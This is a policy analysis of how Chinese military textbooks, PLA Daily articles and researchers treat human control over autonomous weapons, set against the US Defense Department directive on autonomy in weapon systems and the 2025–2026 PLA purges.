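# How Chinese military doctrine treats human control over autonomous weapons

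## The claim that China neglects human control, and how to test it

Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action. Several armed forces already use limited versions, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles, and progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is widening the range of targets and settings in which such weapons could work. China is among the countries developing them. Its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), answer to the Communist Party through the Central Military Commission. PLA writers expect a coming stage of "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI and autonomy are central.

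Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that already restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Since 2017, the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has handled this work and drafted possible rules. CCW members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an outcome. Diplomats there use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS) but have never agreed on what it covers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

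American officials and analysts often say that China will field autonomous weapons with little regard for whether people can control them. This claim matters because senior Pentagon officials have said that rivals' programmes may force the United States to build the same weapons.

### The claim and its versions

The fullest statement of this claim is *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter in the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a panel of technology executives, scientists and former officials that Congress created in 2018. The commissioners found "little evidence that U.S. competitors have equivalent rigorous procedures" for designing these weapons responsibly and using them lawfully. Neither Russia nor China had published anything like the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, and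 the commissioners described their processes as "secret, if they exist at all". They warned that the United States could not assume that other countries would test their weapons well enough for them to work as intended, or that foreign designers would respect international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. IHL requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and take precautions.

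The evidence for this claim is thinner for China than for Russia. The commissioners' example of a rival that deploys risky, under-tested weapons is Russia, which sent poorly performing robotic ground vehicles into combat in Syria. They report that China is adding autonomous functions to a range of military systems and that it exports armed drones such as the Blowfish A3, which the manufacturer, Ziyan, advertises as capable of autonomous lethal strikes. A sales claim is weak evidence of what a drone can do, and even weaker evidence of the rules under which the PLA would use one.

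Five years later, the charge appeared in presidential policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Donald Trump issued on 5 June, says that "our competitors" had been using AI and autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". It gives no example and names no country, though most readers will think of China first. The memorandum also orders the intelligence agencies to prioritize collecting information on foreign AI, including how it is governed, which suggests the administration does not think its information is complete yet.

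These statements contain different charges, which need different evidence. The commissioners' main charge is that China lacks rules, or at least lacks rules as rigorous as the American ones. The White House complaint is about conduct, so it could apply to a country that has no rules or to one that ignores them. People who worry about a war over Taiwan may instead fear that China would drop its rules once fighting began, even if it kept them sincerely in peacetime. Neither document makes that prediction outright. The commissioners come closest when they write that Chinese or Russian commitments under a treaty banning autonomous weapons "likely would be empty ones", and when they describe how competition could push states to field untested systems and leave people less time to oversee them. But the argument about competition applies to every army, including the American one.

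### What "control" can mean

People who argue about human control over weapons often mean different things by it. Some mean decision authority, which is who has the right to decide on an attack and who answers for it afterwards. Others mean whether anyone can stop or correct the weapon once it is running. Still others mean predictability, which is whether the weapon does what its designers and users expected, including in places and against tricks that the designers did not foresee.

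A weapon can meet some of these meanings of control without meeting the others. A leader who orders the launch of a ballistic missile has complete decision authority, and the missile will very probably fly where its crew aimed it, but nobody can call it back. A drone with a reliable stop button and an erratic image classifier can be stopped, but it may misidentify its target. The White House memorandum separates two of the meanings, defining "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, and "reliability" as the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. Chinese official papers tend to use one word, *kekong*, which translators render as "controllable" or sometimes "manageable". It can cover both stopping a system and having it behave as intended. A Chinese promise of controllable weapons may therefore not specify who decides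 on an attack.

The distinction between authority and predictability matters for a Party army. Leaders who fear disobedient officers have a strong motive to keep decisions about force in their own hands, and would be wary of software for the same reason. That fear gives them much less reason to pay for years of testing. China could therefore plausibly be strict about authority and lax about predictability, and an observer who looked at only one would get the wrong impression.

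The person's role also has a standard vocabulary, which refers to a "loop", meaning the cycle of finding a target, choosing it and firing. A missile-defence battery guarding an airbase, for example, has a radar, a computer and a set of interceptors.

- With a human *in* the loop, the computer displays each incoming missile and holds fire until an operator approves the shot.
- With a human *on* the loop, the battery fires by itself while an operator watches and can halt it.
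- With a human *out of* the loop, the battery fires and nobody can step in.

If twenty missiles arrive within thirty seconds, an operator in the loop has a second and a half for each, which is enough to press a button but hardly enough to judge anything. An operator on the loop may spot a mistake, such as a friendly aircraft returning among the missiles, only after the interceptor has launched. The labels describe what a person is allowed to do, but not whether they have the time or information to do it. They also leave out the commander who switched the battery to automatic that morning, which was arguably the most important decision of the day.

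Usage also varies. The Congressional Research Service applies "human out of the loop" to any weapon that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if a person could still intervene. A stricter usage reserves the term for weapons in which nobody can intervene. A battery with a working stop button but nobody at the screen is out of the loop only in the looser sense. The difference matters in diplomacy because China proposes to ban only weapons that, among other features, nobody can terminate once they have started. According to a July 2026 article in Just Security, even American discussions routinely conflate the Pentagon's own categories.

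### The American standard of comparison

NSCAI measured China against the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in November 2012 and reissued in January 2023. Its central requirement is that designers build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

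The Congressional Research Service explains that the phrase calls for human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and that US policy does not prohibit LAWS. Many news reports have wrongly treated the phrase as a rule that a person must control the weapon by hand, and some have wrongly reported that the United States forbids autonomous weapons. A 2018 US government paper described "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. NSCAI argued that requiring a person to authorize every step of an attack would be "neither realistic nor desirable", partly because commanders might then use cruder, unguided weapons that kill more civilians.

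In the United States, Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version of the directive makes clear what an appropriate level of judgment is or who determines it. Most Western readers would probably find an equally vague Chinese rule evasive.

The directive is more concrete about stopping and predictability. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from its operator. The operator needs clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Testers must show that the weapon functions as anticipated in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The Congressional Research Service adds that a system must be tested again if its operating state changes, for instance through machine learning. Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal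 development and from three before fielding.

The exceptions to the American requirement for senior review matter for any comparison with China. The battery in the example above, running automatically under an operator's supervision, needs no such review, because the Department of Defense exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, so long as their targets are objects rather than people. In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for other weapons, although a law for fiscal year 2026 now requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver. Anyone who suspects that China would relax its procedures in combat should consider that American policy lets officials lawfully waive one of its main safeguards in wartime.

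In late 2026 the directive's future is unsettled. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (3 March 2026) said that a January Pentagon memo on AI had "apparently removed" the requirement of human judgment. That was probably premature, since the Congressional Research Service still described the requirement as current policy on 26 March. In June, another memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no updated text seems to have been published by early December, though one may exist. The January 2023 version is therefore still the one to use for comparison.

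Congress may meanwhile define the central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill on 10 June that would write the phrase into law and specify what it requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and intervene or terminate its operation, fail-safes would have to allow manual control, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. The bill was still only a committee draft that summer. If it becomes law, the American standard will be considerably stricter than the one NSCAI had in mind.

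### What counts as PLA doctrine

Foreign readers have no access to any Chinese counterpart to Directive 3000.09. The documents they can read differ greatly in authority, and much of the disagreement over Chinese intentions comes from quoting one kind as if it were another.

The Central Military Commission binds PLA officers through classified regulations and operational outlines. In November 2020, for example, Chinese state media announced that a trial outline for joint operations had come into force, and gave its title, its date and some general remarks about its purpose, but the text remains secret. If China has a rule on who may authorize an autonomous attack, it is most likely in one of these documents, where outsiders would not see it.

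The textbooks from which officers learn strategy and campaigns, chiefly those of the Academy of Military Sciences and the National Defense University, rank next in authority. The best known is *Science of Military Strategy*, which has several editions; a US Air Force institute has translated the 2020 edition into English. Foreign analysts take these books seriously because committees of senior scholars write them and because the academy also helps draft the secret regulations. But the books are teaching material, and the scholars describe existing practice in some passages and argue for future practice in others, often without marking the difference. A book on a fast-moving technology is also out of date within a few years.

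The military press is less authoritative but publishes far more. *PLA Daily* is the Central Military Commission's newspaper, so its unsigned editorials state the leadership's position. But most of what foreigners quote about AI comes from signed articles on its theory pages, where officers and researchers try out ideas and sometimes contradict one another. A colonel's article praising machine-speed warfare shows that the censors found the idea acceptable to discuss, but it doesn't show whether any commander has adopted it.

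Papers that China submits to the United Nations come from the Foreign Ministry, which is part of the government and gives no orders to troops, though the PLA presumably has a say in them. They are public, usually in English, and are the most authoritative texts available on what China wants other states to accept. They are the weakest evidence of the instructions that a PLA missile brigade works under. Foreigners can generally read less of the documents that bind Chinese officers more firmly, which makes the subject hard to study.

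It also weakens the argument that China has no rules because it has published none. NSCAI was right that China had published no equivalent directive, and secrecy is a real problem because other states cannot check a rule they cannot read. But China's military routinely classifies its operational regulations, so the lack of a published rule is poor evidence that none exists. Failed searches cannot prove that China lacks rules, though a single authentic document could disprove it.

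To show that China ignores its rules, a critic would need to know both the rules and China's behaviour, and the behaviour is also hard to observe. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the PLA, concluded in a 2020 Brookings paper that public information was not enough to judge confidently whether, when or how far the PLA had fielded weapons with greater autonomy. Tests, exports and purchasing notices have since added to the record, but they reveal more about what a weapon can do than about its crew's orders.

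The prediction that China would drop its rules in war is the hardest to test, because the PLA has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, decades before its writers took up "intelligentized" warfare. The closest substitute is to study how the PLA prepares, specifically whether textbook authors want commanders to hand over decisions when communications fail, and whether engineers build drones that turn back or keep looking for targets after losing their radio link.

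## Commander or machine: what PLA textbooks and newspapers say about who decides

Senior PLA officers learn about intelligentized warfare from the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook that China's National Defense University published that August. A team led by Lieutenant General Xiao Tianliang, the university's deputy commandant, coordinated the book. Joel Wuthnow, who studies the PLA at the U.S. National Defense University, compared it with the 2017 edition in *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook* (China Brief, 2021). He considers it teaching material, not doctrine, but thinks its writers had probably seen classified documents, including China's formal military strategy.

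In their postscript, Xiao's team give the shift from "informationization" (linking forces through computers, sensors and networks) to intelligentization as one reason for the new edition. They added a passage on how local wars are steadily taking on "intelligentized features", and most of the chapters on individual services now name intelligentization as something to develop. But none of the changes Wuthnow lists concerns who may authorize an attack by an autonomous weapon. One change he found especially interesting concerns control over soldiers. It is a new section on wartime political work, meaning the Party's efforts to unify the thinking of its troops and keep its own organizations strong in combat. Xiao's team justify the section partly by the changing character of war, in which they see enemies trying harder to demoralize Chinese soldiers and incite defections.

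*Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) goes further and identifies in the textbook a "decisive doctrinal turn" towards human–machine collaboration, with AI speeding up decisions at the centre instead of passing them down to junior commanders. Centralized decisions would suit an army controlled by the Party. But Mayer's source for the point about centralization is an article by the political scientist M. Taylor Fravel rather than the textbook, and Wuthnow concluded that the edition was "not a fundamental rethinking" of Chinese strategy. The textbook is good evidence that senior officers learn to expect intelligentized war, but poor evidence of what they learn about handing decisions to machines.

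The PLA's 2011 dictionary of military terms defined an "artificial intelligence weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically, according to *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Kania, 2018). The definition does not mention an operator, but it only describes a category of weapon, and Kania cautions that PLA thinking has moved on since 2011. Most of the debate among PLA writers about who should decide takes place in newspapers.

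### Why most writers keep people in command

Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021), in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, surveyed this argument for CNA, an American research organization. They searched Party, government and military outlets for articles on "intelligent warfare" and "military intelligentization". The search covered the period from 18 October 2017, when Xi Jinping told a Party congress that the PLA would speed up intelligentization, to 1 December 2020. They found 52 articles and sorted them by theme. *PLA Daily* published 69% of them, or about 36, and researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences wrote more than a quarter. The sample is small and includes several authors more than once, so the report's "most" and "some" are rough guides to opinion in the PLA.

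Most of the writers wanted people to stay in command, above all at the strategic level, where leaders decide whether to start fighting and when to stop. At the tactical level, where units fight, most envisaged only limited human control of machines. The majority view is therefore weaker than a rule requiring a person to approve each attack.

Many of these writers start from Mao Zedong's 1938 claim that weapons are important in war but people, not things, decide the outcome. Several cite their Marxist and Maoist training when they call people the "decisive factor". Two of them argued in *PLA Daily* in June 2020 that technology works only through human initiative, and called human control of AI "an intrinsic requirement of the ethics of war". Another appealed to the PLA's history, in which flexible tactics let a weaker army beat stronger ones, and doubted that an intelligent machine could invent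 such tactics.

Very few of these arguments require a person to approve an attack. Some writers argue that people will always have to design, build and manage intelligent weapons, but that would also be true of a drone that hunted for targets on its own for a week. Others argue that war remains a conflict between people, won by influencing the people on the other side. That explains the purpose of fighting but doesn't settle who picks the targets. The claim that machines lack human creativity does support a role for the commander during battle, but it depends on the limits of machines, so it gets weaker as AI improves. Pollpeter and Kerrigan suspect that the degree of human control these writers want may depend on technical progress.

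In a January 2020 article in *PLA Daily*, Fu Wanjuan, Yang Wenzhe and Xu Chunlei combined the premise with autonomy. They included the decisive role of people among the things that will stay the same in intelligentized war, but expected people to exercise that role by writing the software, supplying the data and setting the goals. The AI would then carry out its orders and accomplish the mission. In a companion article on what will change, published a week later with a different third author, Xu and Yang predicted a "command brain" that fuses commander and computer, with joint human–machine decisions as the normal method of command.

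The strictest writer in the CNA sample wrote that commanders at all levels must "personally make decisions" and issue combat orders, and that total autonomy for machines would be "a disaster for the whole human race". But this writer allowed that autonomous systems might one day run without human control, so long as people chose when and how to use them. Pollpeter and Kerrigan also mention an article that seems to call for human control at every step from finding a target to attacking it. Their footnote leads instead to an essay about Chinese emigrants, so readers can't check what the article said.

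### The case for letting machines decide

A minority of the writers expected machines to replace people altogether because machines are faster. Military theorists in many countries describe combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, which the American pilot John Boyd called the OODA loop. A side that completes the cycle faster forces its opponent to respond to situations that no longer exist. If one side re-plans every ten seconds and the other side's staff needs five minutes, the faster side has changed its plan thirty times before the slower side's orders go out. Dong Jianmin, one of the more prolific writers on the subject, argued in 2019 that decisions that rely on commanders alone would come too late to be useful. Chai Shan, in *PLA Daily*, expected AI-enabled command systems to run the whole loop so quickly and so well that they would replace people.

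Li Minghai of the National Defense University went further, taking the 2016 defeat of the Go champion Lee Sedol by Google's AlphaGo program as a sign that neural networks would eventually make strategic decisions and take people "out of the loop". The analogy is weak because Go has fixed rules, a board both players can see in full, and an undisputed winner, so a program can play itself millions of times and learn from the results. Nobody can replay a war over Taiwan that way. The argument that machines decide faster is stronger, but it applies mainly to engagements that last seconds, such as missile defence. A leader deciding whether to start a war or offer a ceasefire rarely loses much by taking an hour.

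The majority and minority camps also overlap. Pollpeter and Kerrigan cite the same 2019 articles by Li and Chai twice, once for the view that machines cannot replace human creativity and again for the view that machines will take over. The two views seem to apply to different periods. In *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (2022), Masafumi Iida of Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies reports that Li gives people the decisions that need artistry and machines the heavy computation. Decisions "entirely without human involvement" come later, and only if neural networks advance far enough.

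These writers mostly agree about the current situation but disagree about how long it will last. Li and Chai were also predicting that machines will push people out, and they may not have wanted that to happen.

### Dividing authority by level of war

The most specific proposal came from Yuan Yun, Gao Dongming and Zhang Yujun of the Academy of Military Sciences, writing in *PLA Daily* on 18 April 2019. According to Iida, they divided command into three levels and assigned authority separately at each. The middle level, the campaign, is a series of battles a commander fights to achieve a larger objective.

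| Level | Decisions | Who should hold authority |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical | Selecting targets and permitting attacks, as in air defence, missile defence and network defence | AI, except where the case is politically sensitive, the objective is special or the setting is complex |
| Campaign | Planning operations, assigning tasks, selecting targets, allocating resources | People, with part of the authority passing to AI |
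| Strategic | Personnel, when to start and end combat, use of weapons that cause mass casualties | People, with AI in a supporting role however good it becomes |

In the tactical examples Yuan and his co-authors give, the machine would have the authority to permit an attack, rather than just advise an officer, because a person would react too slowly. They thought this transfer of authority was already speeding up.

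The American position is closer to this position than public statements from Washington suggest, since it too allows fast defensive weapons to fire without a person approving each shot. But the American directive also requires realistic testing and limits on the time and area of an attack. The three Chinese authors, at least in Iida's account, divide authority without setting comparable conditions for the machine that receives it.

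Their exceptions could also cover most fighting in the Taiwan Strait, where almost any engagement would be politically sensitive and most would take place in a complex setting, with civilian ships and aircraft nearby. A cautious commander could keep a person in charge of nearly everything, while an impatient one could read the exceptions so narrowly that they hardly mattered. The proposal deserves more attention than a lone colonel's column because its authors' academy helps draft the PLA's secret regulations. Still, the title presents it as one more contribution to a discussion of "autonomous decision making". Iida found no consensus among PLA writers on how to divide the work, or even on what to call it. Some wrote of "joint" decisions by people and machines, others of "mixed" ones.

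Later *PLA Daily* articles have kept the idea of a gradual handover. Jaehwan Lim, a political scientist at Aoyama Gakuin University in Tokyo, reports in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (2026) that when the newspaper's writers discuss autonomy, they usually describe a progression from a human in the loop to a human on the loop, and finally to a human out of the loop. In this account, the requirement for human approval is temporary and gives way to human supervision. Lim adds that the commanders in these articles delegate only limited autonomy and keep the authority to intervene. If so, the writers cannot be using "out of the loop" in its strict sense. This is consistent with Kania's earlier view that the PLA had fewer visceral objections to a human on the loop, provided the weapon remained controllable.

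A more reassuring article appeared in *PLA Daily* on 31 December 2024. *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025), a South China Morning Post report reprinted in The Star, summarizes its argument. According to the article, AI should analyse data and suggest actions while final decisions "rest with human commanders", partly to guard against errors in systems whose reasoning nobody can inspect, and partly because commanders, unlike machines, can answer for their decisions. The article favours a model in which "humans plan and AI executes".

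That slogan is ambiguous. If a commander plans to destroy the air defences around a port, a weapon "executing" the plan could fly to the coordinates of a radar that an officer has picked, or it could search the port for radars and attack whatever matches. The second is an autonomous weapon by any ordinary definition. In 2019, two other Chinese writers wanted people to assign the mission, handle targeting and define success, and AI-enabled weapons to carry out the reconnaissance, strikes and damage assessment autonomously.

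The 2024 article makes one concrete claim, that even advanced systems such as autonomous missile defence typically rely on human operators for the final decision. Yuan and his colleagues had wanted to give the machine command authority in several cases, including missile defence. Both articles may be right, since the 2024 article describes current practice and the earlier one recommended a future practice.

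### Counting the promises

Hand-picked articles like these may not be representative, a problem Lim partly avoids by counting. He collected more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles from January 2018 to June 2026 and searched their full text for Chinese terms. About 57,000 dealt with AI, command or Party control. Within these, he counted the articles on AI and command that explicitly placed the final decision, or responsibility for it, with a human commander.

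| *PLA Daily* articles | 2018 | 2025 | Increase | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioning AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6-fold | 15% |
| Linking AI to command | – | – | roughly 3-fold | about 17% |
| Asserting the commander's final authority | 45 | 153 | 3.4-fold | 19% |

Assertions of human authority grew fastest, but only by a small margin, rising from 4.7% to 6.1% of all articles on AI. Articles about AI and command are a better comparison, since nobody expects an article on drone maintenance to discuss who gives orders. Those articles roughly tripled. If the assertions had also tripled, from 45, there would have been 135 in 2025, and there were 153. The newspaper's growing coverage of AI and command therefore accounts for about 90 of the 108 additional articles, and it would account for the other 18 too if "roughly tripled" meant 3.4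 times. If the PLA were preparing its officers to obey machines, one would expect growing enthusiasm for AI to crowd out the message of human authority, and over seven years it has not. But the numbers don't show that the PLA has become much more insistent on that authority.

Lim acknowledges that keyword searches measure only how often writers use certain phrases. Nobody read and classified each article by hand. "Human-in-the-loop" was one of the phrases counted as asserting human authority, so an article that treated the human in the loop as a stage to leave behind might have been counted with those that defended it, although Lim's rule was meant to catch only explicit assertions. Lim does not give a matching count of articles that would let a machine decide. He reports only that the idea of AI replacing commanders gets "almost no support", but Pollpeter and Kerrigan, who read far fewer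 articles, found a minority that expected it.

Nothing appears in *PLA Daily* without official approval, so Lim treats its articles as evidence of a position the institution has committed itself to, and makes no claim about what officers privately think. That seems right, because an official newspaper may repeat a principle when everyone accepts it or when the editors worry that people don't, and the counts would look the same in both cases. Iida, Pollpeter and Kerrigan, and Lim all rely heavily on *PLA Daily*, as does a study from NDU Press (2025), so their agreement is partly due to their shared source.

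Lim found that, by well over twenty to one, the articles defend human command in operational language, about commanders and battlefields, rather than in the language of Party control. Their central reason is that only a person can bear responsibility for war. Unlike the argument from human creativity, this one still holds as the technology improves, because a court or a Party committee cannot punish even a better machine. But it is an argument about decision authority, and it supports only limited human control. An officer who switches a missile battery to automatic in the morning can bear responsibility for everything it shoots down that day without having judged any of the individual shots.

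Most of these articles also come from military outlets, and officers who write that AI cannot replace officers are defending their own profession. Lim notes that arguing for the commander's prerogatives protects the officer corps against interference from both algorithms and politicians. The Party leadership may not share the officers' view of how indispensable they are.

### What distrust implies

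Some analysts argue from the PLA's command culture instead of its newspaper. Unfortunately they reach opposite conclusions from much the same facts.

Kania argued in 2018 that the PLA would be slow to trust machines. Its command culture puts centralized control first, and its leaders hesitate to give even human subordinates much latitude. They would presumably be more hesitant about software whose behaviour they cannot fully predict. She mentions a Chinese chatbot that went offline after answering "No" when asked if it loved the Communist Party. For these reasons, and because the technology was still brittle, Kania thought the PLA was unlikely to send fully autonomous weapons into battle.

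Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also think that China's leaders distrust their own chain of command. But in *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), an article in Foreign Affairs, they draw a different conclusion, that the PLA may lean on AI to make up for what they call a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. According to The Decoder's summary of the article, *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, the systems they have in mind would predict an enemy's movements and help commanders who might otherwise be overwhelmed in a fast war. They worry that officers who rely too heavily on computer analysis could misread military or diplomatic signals and escalate a conflict by mistake. Their evidence comes from the purchasing requests they also used for *China's Military AI Wish List*.

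FPRI (2025), a Philadelphia think tank, described AI war-gaming and predictive models as China's substitute for combat experience. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, from the National Bureau of Asian Research, raised the possibility that continuing corruption at the top could lead the PLA's leaders to seek AI-enabled command as protection against disloyal officers.

The disagreement arises partly because Kania was writing about weapons, while Bresnick and his colleagues were writing about decision-support systems, which sort information or propose actions but do not attack anything themselves. In a war over Taiwan, a program in Beijing that tracked every ship and recommended which to strike would let the central leadership watch and overrule a theatre commander it did not trust. Neither Beijing nor the theatre commander could control a swarm of drones that chose its own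 targets after jamming cut its radio link. A leader obsessed with central control should therefore want the program and be nervous about the swarm. Chinese theorists seem to see the appeal of decision-support systems. CSBA's *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* reports that they expect collaboration between people and machines to improve the PLA's centralized decision-making enormously. But not everyone in the PLA agrees; Dong Jianmin thought that intelligentized war would make the traditional vertical chain of command unworkable.

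Distrust does not clearly favour human control, even over weapons. When the radio link fails, the alternative to an autonomous drone may be a pilot, who can defect, refuse an order or panic. The drone won't do these things, but it may malfunction and attack a fishing boat. Whether a suspicious leader prefers the pilot depends on whether he fears disobedience more than malfunction, and we can't infer that from a "centralized command culture". If the same culture can explain the PLA either shunning or embracing autonomous weapons, it's not much use for predicting which the PLA will do.

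Armies with experienced officers are buying decision-support software too, which further weakens the argument that distrust drives the PLA towards AI. The Decoder mentions the Pentagon's Maven Smart System and a similar network for American forces in the Pacific. Bresnick and his colleagues think the American programs focus more on planning and managing forces, but the purchases alone do not reveal the motive. The published texts don't support distrust as a motive either. No article in the CNA sample proposed using AI to compensate for the weaknesses of PLA officers, and Lim found no such proposal in his much larger collection. However, an officer would find it awkward to propose this in the Central Military Commission's own newspaper, so the lack of such proposals is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

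Lim goes further and sees a conflict between *PLA Daily*, which rejects replacing commanders, and a leadership that appears to be attempting it. The two are easier to reconcile than he suggests. Suppose an acting commander, eight months in the post, receives a ranked list of forty targets from a system approved by Beijing and signs it. He has made the final decision and will answer for the result, as the newspaper requires. But if he lacked the experience, time or nerve to question any of the targets, the machine has in practice replaced him.

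### The purges of 2025 and 2026

Such commanders have become more common. In October 2025 the Party stripped Miao Hua, who had run the PLA's political work, of his posts. On 24 January 2026 China's defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. They were the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. By August 2026, Lim writes, the seven-member commission had shrunk to Xi and Zhang Shengmin, who made his career in discipline inspection and has never commanded troops in the field. Liu's post was empty for the first time since the Cultural Revolution. Lim cites one estimate that barely a fifth of the key leadership positions are filled permanently and nearly half on an interim basis.

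Lim thinks the purges and the PLA's interest in AI both come from Xi's distrust of his commanders, and that AI may be a bet that technology can repair the damage. The purges may have given Xi another reason to continue the drive for AI, but they cannot have started it. He called for faster intelligentization in 2017, and the CNA sample shows that PLA writers were debating machine command well before the commission emptied. The purges have not obviously slowed the PLA down. Erickson (2026), in *Latest Pentagon Report*, writes that the Pentagon's December 2025 assessment found both disruption and progress, with China still advancing towards its 2027 goals for a war over Taiwan. That assessment predates the fall of Zhang and Liu. Wuthnow, whose views Lim also reports, expects the disruption to be temporary.

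The purges concentrate decision authority in fewer hands, above all Xi's, which has probably made a large attack without approval from the top less likely. But they weaken human control lower down, because they remove the people best able to tell when a machine's recommendation is wrong and make the survivors wary of taking initiative. An officer who wrongly overrules an approved system bears the blame alone.

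Lim also identifies a danger in the data. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have good reason to exaggerate their units' readiness, and a decision-support system that learns from their reports will learn the exaggerations. The leadership knows about the false reporting, since disciplinary regulations that the Central Military Commission issued at the end of 2025 warn against "fabricated training results". In 2025 *PLA Daily* published 77 articles about the quality of data for AI, up from nine in 2018. Yet Lim found no article discussing both AI and data integrity that connected the problem to officers misreporting under political pressure. He admits that this may only mean that nobody can publish the connection.

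The purges are a greater threat to the software that helps China's leaders judge whether they can win a war than to the weapons they would use in it. A headquarters program that estimates which brigades are ready to cross the Strait depends on what the brigades report about themselves, and frightened officers have a motive to falsify those reports. A drone that recognizes ships is trained on images and radar returns, which those officers have no motive to falsify.

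## What Chinese defence researchers say can go wrong with military AI

A commander with full authority over a weapon can still lose control of it if its software misreads a radar return or an enemy feeds its camera a false image. Chinese engineers and officers write about such failures fairly openly. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) surveys what they published in Chinese-language journals between 2020 and 2022.

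He searched CNKI, a large Chinese database of journals, for titles and abstracts that paired "weapon" with "artificial intelligence", or paired "deterrence", "nuclear weapons" or "strategic stability" with "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning". He discarded irrelevant results, read 130 articles in full, and logged the complaints and recommendations in the 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. People at PLA institutions wrote 20 of the 59, researchers in the arms industry 16, and academics at civilian universities 12. The writers of the other 11 had other affiliations or stated none.

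Most of Bresnick's search terms concern nuclear deterrence and stability, so the search was likely to turn up authors who worry about escalation. He reports that most of the authors he cites think new technologies could undermine strategic stability, but this is weak evidence of what Chinese specialists in general think. He also counts a recommendation to develop a technology as evidence that China is weak in it, since openly criticizing the PLA can damage a career. That is reasonable, though engineers everywhere recommend more research in their own field. The study is a good guide to which failures Chinese specialists have thought about, but it can't reliably show how widespread the worry is.

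### The failures they expect

A neural network learns patterns from examples instead of following rules that an engineer wrote, so its designers often can't explain why it classified one ship as a warship and another as a ferry. Bresnick lists more examples of researchers raising this problem than any other problem with trustworthiness. One paper describes a particular risk in using such software for nuclear command or early warning. Others describe adversarial samples, inputs that an enemy alters to make a model err. For instance, an enemy might paint a pattern on a truck so that a classifier labels it a bus. The researchers fear that unreliable systems could start or escalate a war, or attack civilians or friendly troops. They also expect soldiers who distrust a system to use it badly or leave it switched off.

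A few of the papers say that AI cannot reason beyond mathematical calculation, which is no longer true. Their complaints about data are less dated, and several are specific to China. The PLA has not fought a war in decades, so it has little combat data to train weapons on, and some of its other data comes from exercises that lack the scale and intensity of real fighting. Researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy write that the military still keeps some of its data on paper, where other units can't use it.

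Even a war might provide less useful training data than expected, because some researchers doubt that anyone could label battlefield data credibly. If a drone films an inflatable decoy of a missile launcher exploding and an analyst labels the footage "launcher", the next model trained on it learns to attack decoys.

Other worries concern the networks, sensors and procedures on which a model depends. Bresnick's authors propose remedies for most of them.

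| Weakness | How it leads to failure | Proposed remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Little combat data | A model trained on exercises meets conditions it has never seen | Simulated data, methods that learn from small samples, help from commercial firms |
| Poor cybersecurity | An enemy corrupts the training data, alters the algorithm or takes over the system | Networks that trust no user by default, automated searches for vulnerabilities, blockchain |
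| Weak sensors | The system falls for a decoy, or can't tell civilian from military ships in crowded waters | Better sensors, or far more of them |
| Fragile radio links | Jamming or deep water cuts a drone off from its operator | 5G, networks that reorganize themselves, more autonomy |
| Thin standards and testing | Devices that work alone fail when engineers connect them | Shared standards and test data, dedicated test sites, tests of each part and then of the whole |

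The disagreement over radio links matters most for human control. Some authors want sturdier networks, which would keep the operator in contact with the drone. Others want to give the drone more autonomy so that it no longer needs contact, even though this literature raises many doubts about AI. An underwater drone with that autonomy can finish its mission without contact, but its operator can't call it off if a ferry enters the area.

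Explicit calls for restraint seem rarer. Bresnick mentions a paper that says deployment must be restricted because of doubts about controllability, and he found at least one expert who urges caution in using military AI. Most of the proposed remedies would improve the technology so that the PLA could use it.

### How to read an indirect warning

Metcalf (2022) found no public PLA policy on the ethics of military AI and only a handful of PLA sources with some authority. His short review, *The PRC considers military AI ethics*, published in the journal Frontiers in Big Data, is based mainly on PLA Daily articles and papers from military research institutes.

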